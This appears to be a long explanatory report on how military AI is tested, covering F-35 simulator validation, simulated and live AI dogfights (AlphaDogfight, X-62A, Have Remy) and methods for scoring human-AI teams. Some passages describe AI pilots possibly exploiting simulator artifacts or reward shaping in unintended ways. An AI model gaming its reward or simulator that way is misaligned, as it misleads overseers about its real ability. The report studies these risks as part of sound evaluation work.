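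The Pentagon had hoped to decide on full-rate production of the F-35 in December 2019, according to Navy Times' *DoD delays key F-35 tests, lowering chance of 2023 production decision* (2023). It approved full-rate production in March 2024. Inside Defense quotes GAO's conclusion that problems with the simulator largely caused the delay. Production continued in the meantime, so insisting on a validated simulator did not keep a largely untested capability out of the fleet. By the end of September 2023, the month of the simulated trials, the US services had 628 F-35s, excluding those reserved for developmental testing.

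### How good was the validation?

The JSE entered testing with 65 known deficiencies against its own requirements, affecting the F-35 model, the simulated battlespace, and models of enemy and friendly forces. Eleven months earlier, the team had cut its list of essential fixes to two, which suggests that it regarded most of the other deficiencies as tolerable for this test. DOT&E reviewed the workarounds, judged that testing would be adequate and approved the plan.

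Outsiders cannot verify that judgment because DOT&E issued its full report only in classified form. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, obtained a heavily redacted copy and explains in *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* that the redactions conceal the overall conclusions. POGO criticizes the aircraft and Congress's poor access to the results, but not the simulator's validation.

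POGO found that the F-35A's stealth fell short of the required standard in every sortie of the test. Real aircraft wear, and maintenance crews struggle to restore their radar-evading surfaces, but a simulated aircraft stays in whatever condition engineers give it. If engineers gave the simulated F-35A its intended signature, it would have been harder to detect than the F-35As that pilots flew on the range. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, which covers the 2025 fiscal year, reports that none of the services had taken further in-flight measurements of the F-35's radar signature since the initial operational test. Anyone updating the simulator therefore lacks recent data on one of the aircraft's most important qualities.

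Under the arrangement that ended the delay, the testers helped to validate the JSE, which they wanted to use, while managing the programme that had to deliver it. They understood what the test required, which the earlier managers may not have. The drawback is that they also had a strong reason to finish. DOT&E's separate review was a useful safeguard, but DOT&E has since lost about half its staff.

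### From test to training

The JSE proved useful for training before the test ended. Pilots from fleet units in the final trials faced a density of threats that AFOTEC says no other training venue could offer. The military has since begun extending the simulator to the F-22 and F/A-18, and it planned a site at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada with up to 12 F-35 cockpits and four F-22 cockpits.

The 2023 accreditation applied to one version of the F-35. For the next version, the 2024 edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* describes a plan to have a model "usable for training" late in fiscal 2025 and to accredit it for tests the following year. Both dates then slipped. Under the revised plan, pilots could use a lightly checked model from late 2025, while testers would wait for accreditation in fiscal 2027. This is sensible, since a squadron can practise usefully with a model that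 testers should not yet rely on to judge the aircraft. But DOT&E was concerned in 2020 when the programme moved management of the JSE into its training office, because the simulator still had to be accurate enough for scored tests.

Keeping a simulator valid costs money for as long as the aircraft keeps changing. The F-35 programme planned three iterations of its latest software for older aircraft and needed at least 13. In 2025 testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on it, many about functions that had worked in earlier versions. DOT&E called it unacceptable that the programme had contracted for only one more "F-35 in a Box" after the 2026 release. If developers retrained an AI-enabled system every month, testers would need a much faster way to repeat the comparison with live data, probably an automated one.

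### Where simulation and reality differ

Physics is the easiest part of a simulator to check against reality. Testers can send the same control inputs to a real drone and a simulated one and compare their paths. They must test in gusts as well as calm air, and near the limits of what the drone can do, because a model that is accurate in gentle turns may be wrong in sharp ones. AI pilots that have moved from simulators to real aircraft provide the most direct evidence of how much errors in the physics matter.

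Sensor errors are harder to notice, because artificial video that looks right to a person may differ from real video in its noise or compression. Testers can check for this by filming a scene, rebuilding it in the simulator and running the software on both. If the detections or confidence scores differ, the videos differ in a way that affects the software. The same applies to radar signals. In 2020 DOT&E found that some equipment at the laboratory that prepares the F-35's threat data could not feed simulated signals to the sensors in a way that replicated open-air performance. Each of the laboratory's test lines had eight high-fidelity signal channels, though the programme's analysis in 2014 had recommended 16 to 20.

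The software may also change between the simulator and the fielded system. If a small drone's processor cannot run the model that developers used in the simulator, they compress it, and the compressed copy can make different mistakes. In its manual on AI, the Department of Defense tells testers to consider this effect when a model moves between platforms.

A simulator should reproduce the timing of a radio link's losses as well as its average quality. If a link loses 10 per cent of its video in evenly spread moments, the operator sees an occasional flicker. If the same losses come together, the operator sees nothing for six seconds in every minute, which is long enough for a truck to disappear into a village. Testers can record real losses in hills, in towns and under jamming, then replay them in the simulator, though a force is unlikely to have recordings of the jamming that an enemy is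 saving for a war.

### When simulators disagree with each other

Large tests often link several simulators, perhaps with live aircraft, and the links introduce errors that none of the parts has alone. Loper and Sitterle describe problems that engineers have documented for decades, including mismatched terrain, unsynchronised clocks and network delay.

A delay causes larger position errors when objects move faster. If a position report arrives 200 milliseconds late, a truck moving at 15 metres per second is three metres from where the drone's simulator places it. Two jets closing at 600 metres per second are 120 metres nearer to each other than the report indicates. A person may not notice a fifth of a second, but an AI that reacts within milliseconds will act on the wrong position every time. During training, it could also learn tactics that work only against opponents whose positions arrive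 late.

Messages can also arrive in the wrong order, so that a tank explodes before anyone has fired at it. Terrain may not match between simulators. If one has a hedge where another has an open field, a truck's crew may believe they are hidden while the drone has a clear view of them. A tester who looked only at the final score would wrongly credit the drone's software with detecting a hidden truck.

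Technical standards such as the High Level Architecture help simulators exchange data and coordinate time, but they do not guarantee that a message means the same thing in each simulator. For example, a "damaged" tank may be unable to move in one simulator and unable to shoot in another. Testers can look for these errors by feeding in a known event, such as one shot at one vehicle, and tracing when it arrives in each simulator and what happens there. If a live aircraft is taking part, testers can compare its recorded track with that of its simulated copy to measure how far the copy has drifted.

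### Simulating civilians

Civilians are much harder to simulate than radio links. A simulated villager may follow a fixed route between home and market, while a real one may run towards an explosion to look for a relative, or carry a length of pipe that looks like a weapon from above. Local footage and traffic counts can correct some of these errors, and actors on a training range can add behaviour that programmers didn't think of. But the actors know nobody will shoot at them, and peacetime traffic counts may be useless once half the population has fled and the rest travel at night.

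Errors in simulating civilians are also more dangerous in one direction than the other. If the simulator contains too few farm vehicles that resemble military trucks, the drone's software will seem better at telling them apart than it is, and its score will overstate its safety in situations where a mistake could kill someone.

### Randomising the settings

Developers can make the software less dependent on any one simulator error by changing the settings from run to run during training, a method called domain randomisation. The drone trains in bright and dull light, with clean and dirty lenses, and in steady and gusting wind. If real conditions fall within the range, the software has a reasonable chance of coping, because it has had to rely on things that stay the same, such as a truck's shape. Randomisation also reduces the reward for exploiting simulator bugs. An AI pilot gains little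 from rolling to escape a radar if the trick works in only a few runs.

The method fails when the error lies in something nobody thought to vary, such as the overly sharp truck edges described earlier. The range of variation is also hard to choose. A narrow range may exclude real conditions, while a very wide one can produce software that is mediocre everywhere because it was built to handle conditions that never occur. Developers also tend to vary each setting separately, but in the field problems occur together. A dust storm obscures the camera and shakes the drone at the same time, and the crew may also be exhausted.

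Randomised training does not validate the simulator. A drone that succeeds in 95 per cent of randomised runs will succeed in 95 per cent of real missions only if the simulator is accurate and its mix of settings matches the conditions units will meet. Developers usually choose the mix to teach the software, so there's little reason to expect a match. Testers still need live flights, preferably in conditions the developers did not choose.

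### The enemy

Testers who model an enemy have to model both its equipment and its behaviour. Equipment is hard to model because a rival may keep a radar's wartime settings secret until it needs them, though analysts can work from intelligence, intercepted signals and sometimes captured hardware. Behaviour is harder because the enemy, unlike the wind, will react to the system under test. A supply unit that loses trucks to a new drone will start moving at night, put out decoys or park beside a school.

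Testers may have no data to validate a model of that reaction. A force preparing for its first war with a particular opponent has never seen how that opponent fights it. Records from other wars describe different armies, or the same army before it learned to fight better. Exercises show only how the force's own soldiers behave when they play the enemy. Experts can judge whether a simulated air-defence crew acts plausibly, but they may all have read the same intelligence reports, so their agreement is weak evidence.

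A poor enemy model is more dangerous in tests of an AI than in tests of a human. If simulated radar crews always switch on their radars when an aircraft is 40 kilometres away, an AI pilot will learn to exploit that habit, and its win rate will partly measure how predictable the programmers made its opponents. A human pilot might exploit the habit too, but would probably be suspicious of an enemy who never varied.

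Testers can use several enemy models with conflicting assumptions. In one, enemy supply trucks scatter when they hear a drone, while in another they stay hidden and rely on decoys. If the software does well against both, the result depends less on either guess. Testers can also ask experienced officers to defeat the system by any means they like, or train a second AI to find tactics that beat it. The second AI may also exploit bugs in the simulator, so someone has to check whether its winning moves would be possible in reality.

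DOT&E wants to draw more on training, exercises and operations for live data. Its *Director's Introduction* describes data from operational theatres as crucial to the continuing validation of complex simulations. These data can show that a model of the enemy is out of date, though usually after units have encountered the new behaviour.

Until such data exist, an accreditation is easiest to defend if it states the enemy behaviour it assumes. "The drone finds nine trucks in ten" is a much stronger claim than "the drone finds nine trucks in ten if they move by day and use no heated decoys". A commander can check the conditions in the second claim against what the enemy is doing that week and stop relying on the score when they no longer hold.

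## What happened when AI pilots moved from simulators to aircraft?

The fullest public record of AI moving from a simulator to an aircraft comes from a series of American programmes that began with simulated dogfights in 2019. By 2023 an AI was flying a real fighter in mock combat against a human pilot. The organisers have published much more about the AI's flight safety than about its performance in these fights.

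### The AlphaDogfight rules

DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, the simulated contest in which an AI beat an Air Force pilot, ended in August 2020. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the eight competing teams spent less than a year developing their AI pilots. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator around an open-source model of how the F-16 flies.

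The runner-up team, from Lockheed Martin, later published the scoring rules. As Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, explain, two aircraft fought for up to 300 seconds and neither fired a shot. An aircraft did damage simply by keeping its opponent inside a two-degree cone extending from its nose, at a distance of between 500 and 3,000 feet. The damage per second was:

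(3,000 − distance in feet) ÷ 2,500

Damage was greatest when the aircraft were 500 feet apart, half as great at 1,750 feet and zero at 3,000 feet. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or its altitude fell below 1,000 feet. If time ran out, the fight was a draw.

The simulator gave the AI the exact position, speed and orientation of both aircraft, with no sensor noise, and let it adjust its controls 50 times a second. Exact data were a large advantage under these rules because the cone is only about 100 feet across at 3,000 feet, so an error of 60 feet in the opponent's estimated position could leave the opponent outside it.

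DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) write in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that APL designed the human pilot's display to match the information the AI received. The pilot still had to read that information from symbols while flying, whereas the AI received it as numbers.

### What the 5–0 result measured

Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat Lockheed Martin 16–4 in the final, and its AI then faced a pilot with the call sign Banger. He had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course, according to Air Force Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. The AI won all five fights, mostly through quick and very accurate gun attacks as the two aircraft met. Banger survived the first passes only in the fifth fight.

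Luck is an unlikely explanation, because a pilot with an even chance in each fight would lose all five only about 3 per cent of the time. Lockheed Martin's AI also beat a graduate of the same course 5–0, so the result did not depend on Heron's method. But both AIs fought in the same simulator with perfect information.

Lockheed Martin's AI learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. An untrained AI might never hold an opponent in the cone, and so never earn a reward to learn from. The team therefore added rewards for intermediate steps, based on expert knowledge of dogfighting. DeMay and colleagues warn that extra rewards often encourage behaviour the developer did not intend. APL trained its most advanced practice opponent by having each new version fight earlier ones.

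Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the programme for DARPA, cautioned that the AI might have been exploiting "some weird digital artifact" and said there had been peculiar behaviour in the fights, according to The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020). DeMay and colleagues also call the perfect information unrealistic. AlphaDogfight showed that an AI could learn to outfly an expert in this simulator, but testing whether any of that skill depended on the simulator required a real aircraft.

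### From the screen to the X-62A

DARPA ran the contest as a preliminary to Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a larger programme intended to build pilots' trust in AI. A pilot who trusted the AI could leave the dogfight to it and manage the wider battle. DARPA originally planned to move from simulators to small drones and then to full-size aircraft. It skipped the drones because it could use the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft and accept commands from AI software. This saved a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

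The AI pilots still went through several stages on the ground. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) describes running them first entirely in software and then in a simulation connected to real hardware. The F-16 is unstable by design, so its flight computer keeps it stable while turning a pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces. The computer did the same for the AI, which controlled the stick, rudder and throttle, so the AI did not have to learn to stabilise the aircraft.

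Search, an Air Force test pilot, reports that a joint Air Force and MIT team took a new type of neural network to live flight within six months. Training for ACE could otherwise take years.

In December 2022 four organisations flew their AI pilots on the X-62A, with a human safety pilot aboard. The opponents and weapons were simulated. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed DARPA's ACE programme, reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulator results. DARPA's announcement doesn't describe the differences. Those details would have been among the programme's most useful findings for other testers. If the aircraft had turned more slowly than it did in the simulator, for example, other developers could have checked their own flight models for the same error.

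### What 100,000 lines of changes mean

The X-62A made 21 test flights for ACE between December 2022 and September 2023. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over that period. That is an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight.

The figure suggests that engineers could respond quickly to what they learned in the air. It is weaker evidence of how much the AI improved, because retraining a neural network changes the numbers stored in it and may not alter any code, while rewriting the software that connects the network to the aircraft could change thousands of lines.

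The changes also make the 21 flights harder to interpret as a test, because they were not repeated trials of one system. Pilots switched between AI pilots, and the team sometimes uploaded new software during a flight, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). This is still a good way to develop software.

### The dogfights of September 2023

For two weeks in September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. Some scenarios started the AI at a disadvantage. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and finished with head-on passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. That was probably their closing speed, which would put them just over a second apart.

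In real aircraft, the AI had to follow rules that did not apply in the early simulations. Defense News reports that the simulated AI pilots had not yet been trained to avoid breaking the jet or to follow combat training rules. For the flights, developers trained the AI to avoid collisions, stay within the aircraft's flight limits and keep a clear line of fire, and tested it on all three, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024).

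Staying 2,000 feet apart also kept the aircraft outside the range at which AlphaDogfight's simulated gun was most effective. Under the 2020 formula, the gun would do 40 per cent of its maximum damage at that distance. The flights therefore could not show how the AI would behave in the very close attacks that the old scoring rewarded most.

Two pilots rode in the X-62A and could disconnect the AI, but Kohler writes that they never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. This is a real safety result, though the small number of flights limits what it shows. Even if all 21 flights had gone without an intervention, and the software had never changed, the record would still be consistent with a true rate of one intervention in eight flights at the 95 per cent confidence level.

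Officials declined to say how often the AI won. Hefron told reporters that the purpose was to demonstrate safe testing, a reasonable aim for the first such flights. But in December 2023 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said that after a DARPA briefing on crewed and uncrewed fighters he understood that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He did not identify the test or give a score. Kendall later rode in the X-62A under AI control. Johns Hopkins APL says its engineers and their partners had run a battery of tests for that flight. The flight showed his confidence in the aircraft but added little evidence about combat.

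Kendall attributed the AI's advantage to speed, contrasting a human reaction time of a few tenths of a second with a microsecond for the AI. In AlphaDogfight the AI could act only once every 20 milliseconds, an interval 20,000 times as long as a microsecond but still much shorter than a human reaction time. Fast reactions help most when the AI already knows where its opponent is.

### The AI did not have to find its opponent

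The X-62A flights kept one of AlphaDogfight's main simplifications, giving the AI the opponent's data directly instead of having it work out the opponent's position from sensors. Search estimates that this data amounted to fewer than 100 values, whereas real sensors might produce megabits every second.

An enemy would not provide this help, so the AI would have to rely on its aircraft's sensors. Radar can give ambiguous readings of range and speed, warning receivers can raise false alarms, and infrared sensors can lose an aircraft against the sky. Jamming can also block an aircraft's GPS. Its backup navigation system may then drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more, or about 2,400 feet in half an hour at the lower rate. If the AI calculated the gap between two friendly aircraft from their reported positions, that error would exceed the distance between the jets at their closest in 2023.

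Search was introducing his own training software, so he had a reason to emphasise what the X-62A could not do. But the Air Force evidently saw a need for sensors too, since it has awarded Raytheon a contract to fit the aircraft with a radar, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). With a radar, testers could measure how much worse the AI performs when it has to find and track its opponent itself.

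### Did pilots trust the AI?

ACE's managers also wanted to know whether pilots would trust the AI enough to concentrate on something else while it fought. In the programme's first phase, the company SoarTech modelled pilots' trust using physiological measurements and data on how they interacted with the AI. The next step was to match that trust to what the AI could do, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*.

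Air Force test pilots then flew in L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa, with cockpit sensors recording their physical responses. According to *Automating Flight Control*, an account of the flights, the AI only generated commands, and a safety pilot carried them out. If that is right, the pilots in the study were relying partly on a human who could refuse a dangerous command, and they may have been more relaxed than with the AI alone.

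Physical signs of trust are also ambiguous. A pilot who stops watching the dogfight may be confident in the AI or may be busy with the other task. In January 2023, the Test Pilot School used simulators to assess how well pilots and the AI were aligned, and DARPA planned follow-up flights in the X-62A.

In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, a study that ACE partly funded, Smith and Schnell added a system to help pilots direct their attention appropriately. Pilots' overall performance and trust rose, and their mental workload fell. The improvement in performance is the strongest part of this result. More trust is useful only if the AI is reliable, since a pilot who trusts a faulty AI more will probably catch fewer of its mistakes.

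### Keeping the aircraft within limits

Trust would matter less for safety if separate software could stop the AI from doing anything dangerous. In September 2024 researchers tested a limiter of this kind on the X-62A. It is based on control barrier functions, a mathematical method that restricts an aircraft more tightly as it approaches a limit. A simplified rule for a minimum altitude would be:

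descent rate ≤ *k* × height above the minimum

If *k* is 0.1 per second, an aircraft 2,000 feet above the minimum may descend at up to 200 feet per second. At 200 feet above it, the maximum is 20 feet per second. The limiter changes a pilot's command only if it would break the rule.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the limiter passed all 14 test points, including some in which a pilot deliberately tried to push the aircraft past its limits. Those attempts are better evidence than a flight in which nobody approaches a limit. But a human supplied the commands. An AI might try rapid combinations of inputs that a human would not, so testers would need to repeat the trials with an AI in control.

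### Dodging a simulated missile

In 2025 Lockheed Martin and students at the Air Force Test Pilot School ran a project called Have Remy, in which AI pilots learned to evade missiles. The developers trained dozens of AI pilots with domain randomisation and moved the best through increasingly detailed simulators. At least five advanced to the aircraft, which made about half a dozen flights over Edwards Air Force Base in California, according to Aerospace America.

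A crew took off manually, chose an AI pilot and a scenario on a tablet, and handed over control. The AI then flew the real aircraft against a simulated missile. The crew took back control once the missile had hit or missed, or if the AI exceeded the safety limits.

Most of the AI's manoeuvres were familiar to fighter pilots, but some were not. On one flight First Lieutenant James Wang expected the aircraft to bank left and pull into a turn. Instead it banked right and pushed its nose down, and the crew floated in their seats as it swung through a wide outside turn and into a dive. The AI may have found a good tactic that humans avoid because it is uncomfortable, or a weakness in the software model of the missile. Flying a real jet can't show which explanation is right when the missile is simulated.

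Wang and two other participants told the magazine that the AI had moved successfully from simulation to flight. They stressed that they were not testing whether it dodged every missile, and some scenarios made escape impossible. They were judging whether the AI flew the real aircraft as they expected from the simulator. However, all three worked on the project, and they did not give an escape rate against real missiles.

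Lockheed Martin says its engineers could diagnose a problem, fix the software and send an update to the aircraft within hours. That is plausible, since ACE's engineers could already switch the X-62A from one project's software to another's in minutes, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory.

### AIR and the VENOM F-16s

DARPA's next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), deals with groups of aircraft fighting beyond visual range. At that range the AI must act on incomplete and uncertain information, and conditions may change from those it trained in.

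AIR's next phase uses F-16s that the Air Force and DARPA have converted for testing under a programme called VENOM. In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that an AI was controlling one of these aircraft in flight tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can switch between human and AI control. According to James Valpiani, DARPA's programme manager at the time, the team automated the aircraft's flight controls and sensors without changing its core software.

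AI can now reportedly fly a modified version of an ordinary fleet aircraft, not just the one-of-a-kind X-62A. With several such aircraft, testers can try group tactics in the air. DARPA also describes the flights as progress towards "dominant" combat AI, which is an aspiration for later phases. Valpiani said that many hard questions remained about how combat AI would perform in the confusion of war and whether it could be trusted.

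### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Air Force wants more than 1,000 Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that will fly with crewed fighters. Kendall said ACE's successes contributed to his decision to go ahead with the programme, DefenseScoop reported. Safety trials with no published win rate therefore helped to justify an investment of billions of dollars. That was defensible to the extent that the decision depended on whether AI could control a fighter safely, but the trials are much weaker evidence that uncrewed jets will win air battles.

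Some of the people closest to ACE made a similar distinction. *Developing the Human Machine Teaming (HMT) Ecosystem* (MacAllister, Nicolas and colleagues, 2023) says that the Pentagon had used ACE and comparable AI projects only in isolated or developmental settings. Javorsek, who by then commanded the Air Force unit that runs operational tests of fighters, co-wrote the paper. Most of his co-authors worked for companies developing this technology, so they had little reason to understate its readiness.

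The paper describes a mission in which one crewed aircraft directs six uncrewed ones against three enemy fighters. An AI that dogfights well would be only a small part of what this mission requires. The aircraft would also need to share data securely, and the paper notes that the F-35 and F-22 could not communicate because their data links were incompatible. The crew would need training, and developers would need detailed recordings from aircraft in regular service, which normally store much less data than test aircraft.

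A 2024 trial came closer to this arrangement. A human battle manager in an L-39 jet used a touchscreen to assign targets to two AI-controlled L-29s, which fought two mock enemy jets with simulated weapons. Unlike ACE's dogfights, the trial tested a human directing more than one AI aircraft in real flight. The Operator Performance Laboratory (2024), the University of Iowa group that worked with Lockheed Martin on the trial, relayed the company's statement that the AI-controlled jets had worked together to defeat their opponents. The trial was a company demonstration, not an independent operational test.

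The Air Force set up an Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada to work out how squadrons should use uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). Its work could help show how many CCA a pilot can direct while also flying and watching for threats, which a one-on-one dogfight doesn't test. To test this fairly, the unit would have to include ordinary fighter pilots as well as test pilots who already know the software.

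### Centaur on the Gripen E

In June 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab announced that it had completed the first test flights of Centaur, an AI pilot from the German defence company Helsing, on the Gripen E fighter, according to SlashGear's *A Human Pilot Battled An AI-Controlled F-16 In A Real Dogfight*. The Gripen E is designed for regular service, and Saab loaded the software directly onto it instead of using an experimental aircraft like the X-62A. The flights included sorties against crewed fighters.

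If the announcement is accurate, Saab and Helsing have shown that an AI pilot can run on a production fighter, which removes one uncertainty about moving from a test aircraft to a fleet. But Saab makes the aircraft and Helsing makes the AI, so both benefit commercially from a successful demonstration. Flying against a crewed fighter also does not show that the AI won, or that it would do as well against a pilot trying to jam or deceive it.

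### What the flights can support

The word "live" covers very different trials, so it helps to separate what was real from what was simulated.

| Trial | Real | Simulated or supplied to the AI | Main published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | Human opponent | Both aircraft; exact positions | AI won 5–0 |
| X-62A, December 2022 | Aircraft | Opponents and weapons | AI flew the jet; "some differences" from simulation |
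| X-62A, September 2023 | Both aircraft and human opponent | Opponent's data | Pilots did not use the safety switch in the dogfights |
| Have Remy, 2025 | Aircraft | Missile | Participants judged the transfer to flight successful |

Simulation almost certainly shortened the work, though nobody can measure by how much, because every programme that built an AI pilot used simulators. Software that learns by trial and error has to fail many times, and it could hardly do that in a real F-16. Have Remy's developers also eliminated most of their dozens of AI pilots before anyone had to fly with them.

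The flights tested whether the AI could control a real jet, and the evidence that it can is fairly strong. Testing it for combat would require a different kind of trial. Testers would keep one version of the AI unchanged, give it only what its own sensors detected, and let the opposing pilots hide, jam and deceive. They would also report losses as well as wins.

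## How can a human-AI team be measured?

The X-62A flights provide little evidence about how well a pilot and an AI work together. That depends partly on whether the pilot notices the AI's mistakes and how much attention it takes to check for them. A human-AI team consists of people and an AI-enabled system that depend on each other to complete a task. By that definition, the reconnaissance drone and the operator who accepts or rejects its recommendations are a team.

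### Why separate tests don't predict the joint result

Suppose the drone's software classifies 90 of 100 vehicles correctly, and its operator, working without it, classifies 80 correctly. Those two scores don't determine how well they will do together. If they never misclassify the same vehicle, at least one of them is right about each vehicle, so the team would score 100 if the operator always chose the right answer when they disagreed, and 70 if the operator always chose the wrong one. But if the operator also misclassifies all ten vehicles that the software gets wrong, perhaps because those vehicles are under trees, the team can't score above 90 by choosing between the two answers.

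*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which an AI was right 73 per cent of the time at each of two tasks, with the same interface and pool of participants. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. At identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues think this is probably because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

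In an analysis of 106 experiments, people with AI did better on average than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding a person lowered performance when the AI was the stronger of the two, but the combination beat both when the person was stronger. Results varied greatly between experiments, which date from 2020 to mid-2023 and cover mostly civilian tasks, so the average is not a reliable guide to how a drone crew would perform. The results do show that testers need to score the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. If law or policy forbids the AI to act alone, comparing the team with the person alone matters most in deciding whether to field the AI, but the AI's own score still shows whether the operator is rejecting correct answers.

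In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, for example by giving the AI the parts it did best. Their average result was positive but too uncertain to rely on. A drone unit could try this approach by having the software search open farmland while the operator searches the villages.

### Outcome, workload and awareness

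Testers should first measure the mission outcome. If the drone crew has to report a supply column, testers should record whether the report arrived in time for someone to act, how accurate the position was and how many false reports the crew also sent.

Measuring response times often exposes problems that accuracy scores miss. If an operator needs 12 seconds to check each recommendation, they can handle five a minute. If the software produces eight a minute, 30 recommendations will be waiting after ten minutes, and a new one will wait six minutes. A truck moving at 15 metres per second travels more than five kilometres in that time. A test that allowed unlimited time for each image would miss this delay, and the operator's accuracy would look excellent.

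Testers commonly measure workload, the demand on the operator, with a questionnaire such as NASA's Task Load Index, which asks people to rate mental demand, time pressure, effort and similar qualities. This captures the strain that the operator is aware of. To measure spare capacity, testers can also give the operator a second task, such as answering radio calls, and record how much slower the answers become when the drone needs more attention. A low workload rating can also mean that the operator has stopped checking the AI's recommendations.

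Situation awareness has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. In a simulator, testers can freeze the action at an unannounced moment, blank the screens and ask the operator where the last truck was, whether the column is moving towards the bridge and what the drone will do in the next minute. They then compare the answers with the simulator's record. The last question is particularly useful for an AI-enabled system, because the operator may know where the enemy is but not that the drone is about to turn back. Freezing the action interrupts the work, so testers should keep those runs separate from the ones they time.

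The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends measuring awareness, communication and clarity about who controls what, under varying stress and fatigue. It leaves the choice of scales to the testers and says the department's measures of human-autonomy teams are "not yet comprehensive or mature". The guidebook excludes decision aids that take no physical action, such as a planning tool that recommends targets to a headquarters, although people can over-rely on such a tool just as a drone operator can over-rely on a drone.

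### Trust and reliance

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to someone or something, and reliance as acting on its advice. It notes that people may accept advice despite reservations about the system that gives it. An operator who rates a drone's software two out of five for trustworthiness may still accept nearly everything it recommends when there are only three seconds to decide. A colleague who rates it five out of five may check every image because the unit's procedures require it.

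Testers need to record both what operators say about the system and how they use it. A questionnaire can reveal why an operator ignored good advice, or indicate that a crew will switch the software off once nobody is watching. It can't establish whether the operator accepted the right recommendations. Loper and Sitterle also distinguish trust from confidence, which can come from being in control. Operators who can cancel any action may rely on a system they don't trust, and may stop relying on it when a new version removes the cancel button.

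Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting correct output is under-reliance. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured these behaviours objectively and found little consensus on how to measure them. Some also counted how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer. Agreement alone is a poor measure, because an operator who always agrees with a 90 per cent accurate system will score well while catching none of its mistakes.

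### One hundred recommendations

Suppose the drone's software makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are correct. The operator accepts 95 per cent of the correct ones and 70 per cent of the wrong ones. For simplicity, assume that the operator corrects every wrong recommendation they reject, and that rejecting a correct one always results in an error.

On average over many such runs, the operator accepts 85.5 of the 90 correct recommendations and turns the other 4.5 into errors. The operator also accepts seven of the ten wrong recommendations and corrects three. The team scores 85.5 plus 3, or 88.5, which is worse than the 90 that the AI scores alone. If the operator corrected six of the ten errors, the team would score 91.5. The team breaks even with the AI at 4.5 corrections, which offset the 4.5 correct recommendations that the operator rejects.

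In general, if *p* is the share of recommendations that are correct, *a* the share of correct ones the operator accepts and *r* the share of wrong ones the operator rejects:

team score = (*p* × *a*) + ((1 − *p*) × *r*)

A more accurate AI is harder for an operator to improve on. If the software were right 99 times in 100, an operator who still rejected 5 per cent of correct recommendations would lose about five percentage points of accuracy and could regain at most one by catching errors. Even an operator who caught every error would lower the score by rejecting more than about 1 per cent of correct recommendations.

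The score treats all errors alike, but a commander would not. Accepting a recommendation that reports an ambulance as a missile launcher may be far worse than missing a truck. Suppose it is ten times as bad. The AI alone makes ten such errors, for a total harm of 100. The first team accepts seven of them and misses 4.5 real targets, for a total of 74.5. That team scores lower than the AI alone but does about a quarter less harm, so testers have to agree on how much weight to give each kind of error before they see the results.

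### Did the AI mislead the operator?

An operator who accepts a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake without the AI. To find out, testers can ask for the operator's own answer first, then show the AI's answer and let the operator change theirs. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review used some version of this method. Here is an invented result for 100 images, some of which show an enemy truck.

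| Operator's first answer | AI's answer | Images | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 6 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 0 |

The operator alone scored 76, the AI 90 and the team 87. The operator agreed with eight of the AI's ten errors, but had already made four of those mistakes before seeing the AI's answer. In the other four cases, the operator had the correct answer and changed it to match the AI's.

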